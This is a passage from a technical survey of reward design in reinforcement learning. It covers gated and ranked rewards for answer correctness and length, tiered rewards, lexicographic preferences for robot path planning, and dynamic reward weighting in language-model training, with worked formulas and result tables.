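where F₁ measures correctness. For a perfect answer, F₁ is 1 and the gate is 0.73. If the terms in brackets add up to less than −1.37, a perfect answer earns less than zero, which is what a completely wrong answer earns. The designer therefore still has to limit the penalties. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, also pays for good working only when the answer is correct, but its formula has four weights. A correct answer earns 0.25, and its working can earn up to 0.86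 more.

Ranking answers avoids most of these weights. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, then shorter answers above longer ones, and uses a learned reward model to settle ties. Two answers almost never have exactly the same length, so the method groups lengths into bins, and the designer must choose the bin width. With bins of 500 tokens, correct answers of 510 and 990 tokens tie on length, while a correct answer of 1,010 tokens ranks below both, however highly the reward model scores it.

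### Tiered rewards

A designer can also sort states into ranked tiers and calculate the amounts with a formula. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, start with three tiers: obstacles, background and goals. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the run. The amounts must satisfy

obstacle < background/(1 − γ) < goal

The middle term is the return for wandering in the background forever, so the rule makes the goal better than wandering and wandering better than an obstacle.

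Their example is a small grid with a goal and a lava square, with γ = 0.9. They compare three sets of amounts that all put lava below background and background below the goal. The last two columns add the returns for an agent that can step straight into lava or reach the goal in three steps, ignoring the chance of slipping:

| Lava | Background | Goal | Wandering forever | Into the lava | To the goal |
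|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.36 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.46 |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | −1.8 | −2.44 |

The first set satisfies the rule. The third breaks it, because ending in lava gives a higher return than wandering, and even a higher return than walking three steps to the goal. The second set is exactly on the boundary. Its return for ending in lava is −1 whether that happens now or in 100 steps, so the agent gains nothing by delaying it. The best policy under the second set was still acceptable in this grid.

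The rule guarantees that no other policy is better than the best one on both counts, meaning that it reaches the goal sooner or more often without hitting obstacles sooner or more often, or the reverse. The proof compares arriving after t steps with arriving one step later. For the goal, the delay changes the return by

γᵗ(1 − γ) × − goal)

This expression is negative under the rule, so delay always lowers the return. For an obstacle, the same expression is positive, so delay always raises it. A policy that did better on both counts would therefore have a higher return than the best policy, which is impossible. Putting the reward amounts in the right order is not enough to guarantee this. Of 1,000 random sets of amounts in the right order, 90.5% led to policies that another policy beat on both counts.

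The designer can apply the rule without knowing how the environment works, but the rule doesn't determine how much risk to take. For a car that earns 0 on the road, 1 at its destination and −c in a crash, any positive c satisfies the rule. As with the published driving rewards, the size of c determines how often the car can crash before parking becomes the better choice. The guarantee allows both driving and parking, since driving reaches the destination more often and parking crashes less often.

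With more tiers, Zhou and colleagues set the top tier to 0 and calculate each lower tier from the one above:

amount = (amount of the tier above)/(1 − γ) − δ

where δ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, three tiers get 0, −0.1 and −1.1. The amounts grow quickly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, five tiers get 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. Once rescaled to lie between −1 and 0, the top two differ by about a millionth, which a neural network can hardly distinguish.

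Zhou and colleagues therefore used γ = 0.5 in their experiments with neural networks, including a door-key task. This discount factor reduces a reward ten steps away to 0.1% of its size. Agents learned faster with the tiered rewards than with a penalty for each step or with potential-based bonuses computed from the tiers. More tiers usually helped, but in a grid with four rooms, performance fell with more than five. With the formula, a designer chooses tiers and a discount factor instead of separate reward amounts.

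### Ranked preferences for robots

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) applies a ranking to robots that have already been trained. The paper's delivery robot must avoid curbs it can't climb and, among the routes it can manage, should prefer those that keep off lawns. A fixed weight that puts curbs first on a short route may put lawns first on a long one, because a long route can cross far more lawn.

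The software repeatedly adjusts the robot's planned paths to reduce driving on lawns. If an adjustment wouldn't reduce the curb risk fast enough, the software adds the smallest correction that does. It then discards all but the paths with the lowest curb risk, and picks from those by lawn and then by progress. These are averages over three rounds of 60 simulated deliveries:

| | No steering | Three tuned weighted sums | Ranking |
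|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 44.3 | 49.7 to 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Metres on lawn per delivery | 9.24 | 6.34 to 6.84 | 2.60 |
| Failures at high steps | 12.0 | 5.7 to 8.3 | 2.0 |
| Metres driven | 27.2 | 27.4 to 27.7 | 36.9 |

The robot drove about 9 metres farther to avoid about 4 metres of lawn. Some owners would accept that and others wouldn't, but a strict ranking can't express that difference. In practice, Jia and How soften the ranking with tolerances, so that paths with nearly equal curb risk count as equal. A wider tolerance allows more trade-offs, and someone has to choose one for each objective.

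They also tested how much tuning each method needs. A robot arm had to pass between fixed obstacles along a requested route. They varied α, which sets how fast the ranking method must reduce the risk of collision, and w, the fixed weight on that risk:

| Value of α or w | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the ranking | 77.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with a fixed weight | 45% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

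Both methods can reach 100% success, but the ranking does so for every α from 0.1 upwards and the fixed weight only at w = 1. Larger weights also made the arm ignore the requested route. When Jia and How quadrupled the size of each adjustment, success at w = 1 fell to 55.6%, and the best fixed weight became 0.1, with 73.3% success. The ranking's success rate fell to 75% with α unchanged.

The two parameters measure different things, so testing them over equal ranges isn't entirely fair. The method has a second constant, β, which caps the improvement it requires. Once α is large enough that this cap applies, raising α further has no effect. Jia and How did not vary β in the same way. On household tasks where the costs stayed similar from one run to the next, the ranking did no better than a tuned weight.

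### Weights that change during training

The opposite approach keeps the weighted sum and has the training software change the weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods of doing this for training language models to be accurate, brief and clear.

The first keeps the designer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by up to 2 when the model has just improved on the best combinations of the three objectives so far, and by 0.5 when it hasn't. This can affect some algorithms, but standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor that all the answers share. Unless the version tested skips that division, the differences reported for GRPO, such as 85.0% accuracy against 83.2%, are probably due to chance.

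The second method raises the weight of an objective when improving it also tends to improve the others, or when the model still has a lot to learn about it. The weights started equal, but the one on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, accuracy was 83.6%, no better than with the best fixed weights, but answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 under fixed weights. On two other models, shorter answers were consistently less accurate and both methods gave limited gains, so a person still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

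Calculating these weights also increased the time per training step by 159% to 189% in measurements by He, Bi and colleagues (2026) in *SAW*. Their own method adds less than 3%. It weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, reasoning that the model has little left to learn from a reward that hardly varies. This addresses a weakness of GDPO, which can inflate random variation of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward to a score of 1.41. Accuracy on tool-calling tasks rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

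In one of these runs, the model mastered correctness before formatting, so the method shifted weight towards formatting. That shift may be efficient, but it doesn't reflect which objective matters more. Adding a constant to a reward also changes the weights. For example, a reward that is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise has a ratio of 1, but adding 3 to it lowers the ratio to 0.14.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead multiply each weight by (1 − s) raised to a chosen exponent, where s is how close the average reward is to its maximum. If formatting is at 95% and correctness at 40%, an exponent of 1 gives correctness 12 times the weight of formatting, and an exponent of 0.5 gives it about 3.5 times the weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short, correct answers to maths problems:

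| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| He and colleagues | 47.4% | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues | 49.9% | 856 |

The last two results are too close to rank, since each varied by about two points between training runs. The best exponent was 0.75 here but 0.5 for a smaller model. Wang and colleagues did not test a length reward that depends on correctness, so the comparison doesn't show whether changing the weights works better than adding a condition. They also point out that a reward can be far from its maximum because the model can't improve it any further. Their formula would keep giving that reward a high weight.
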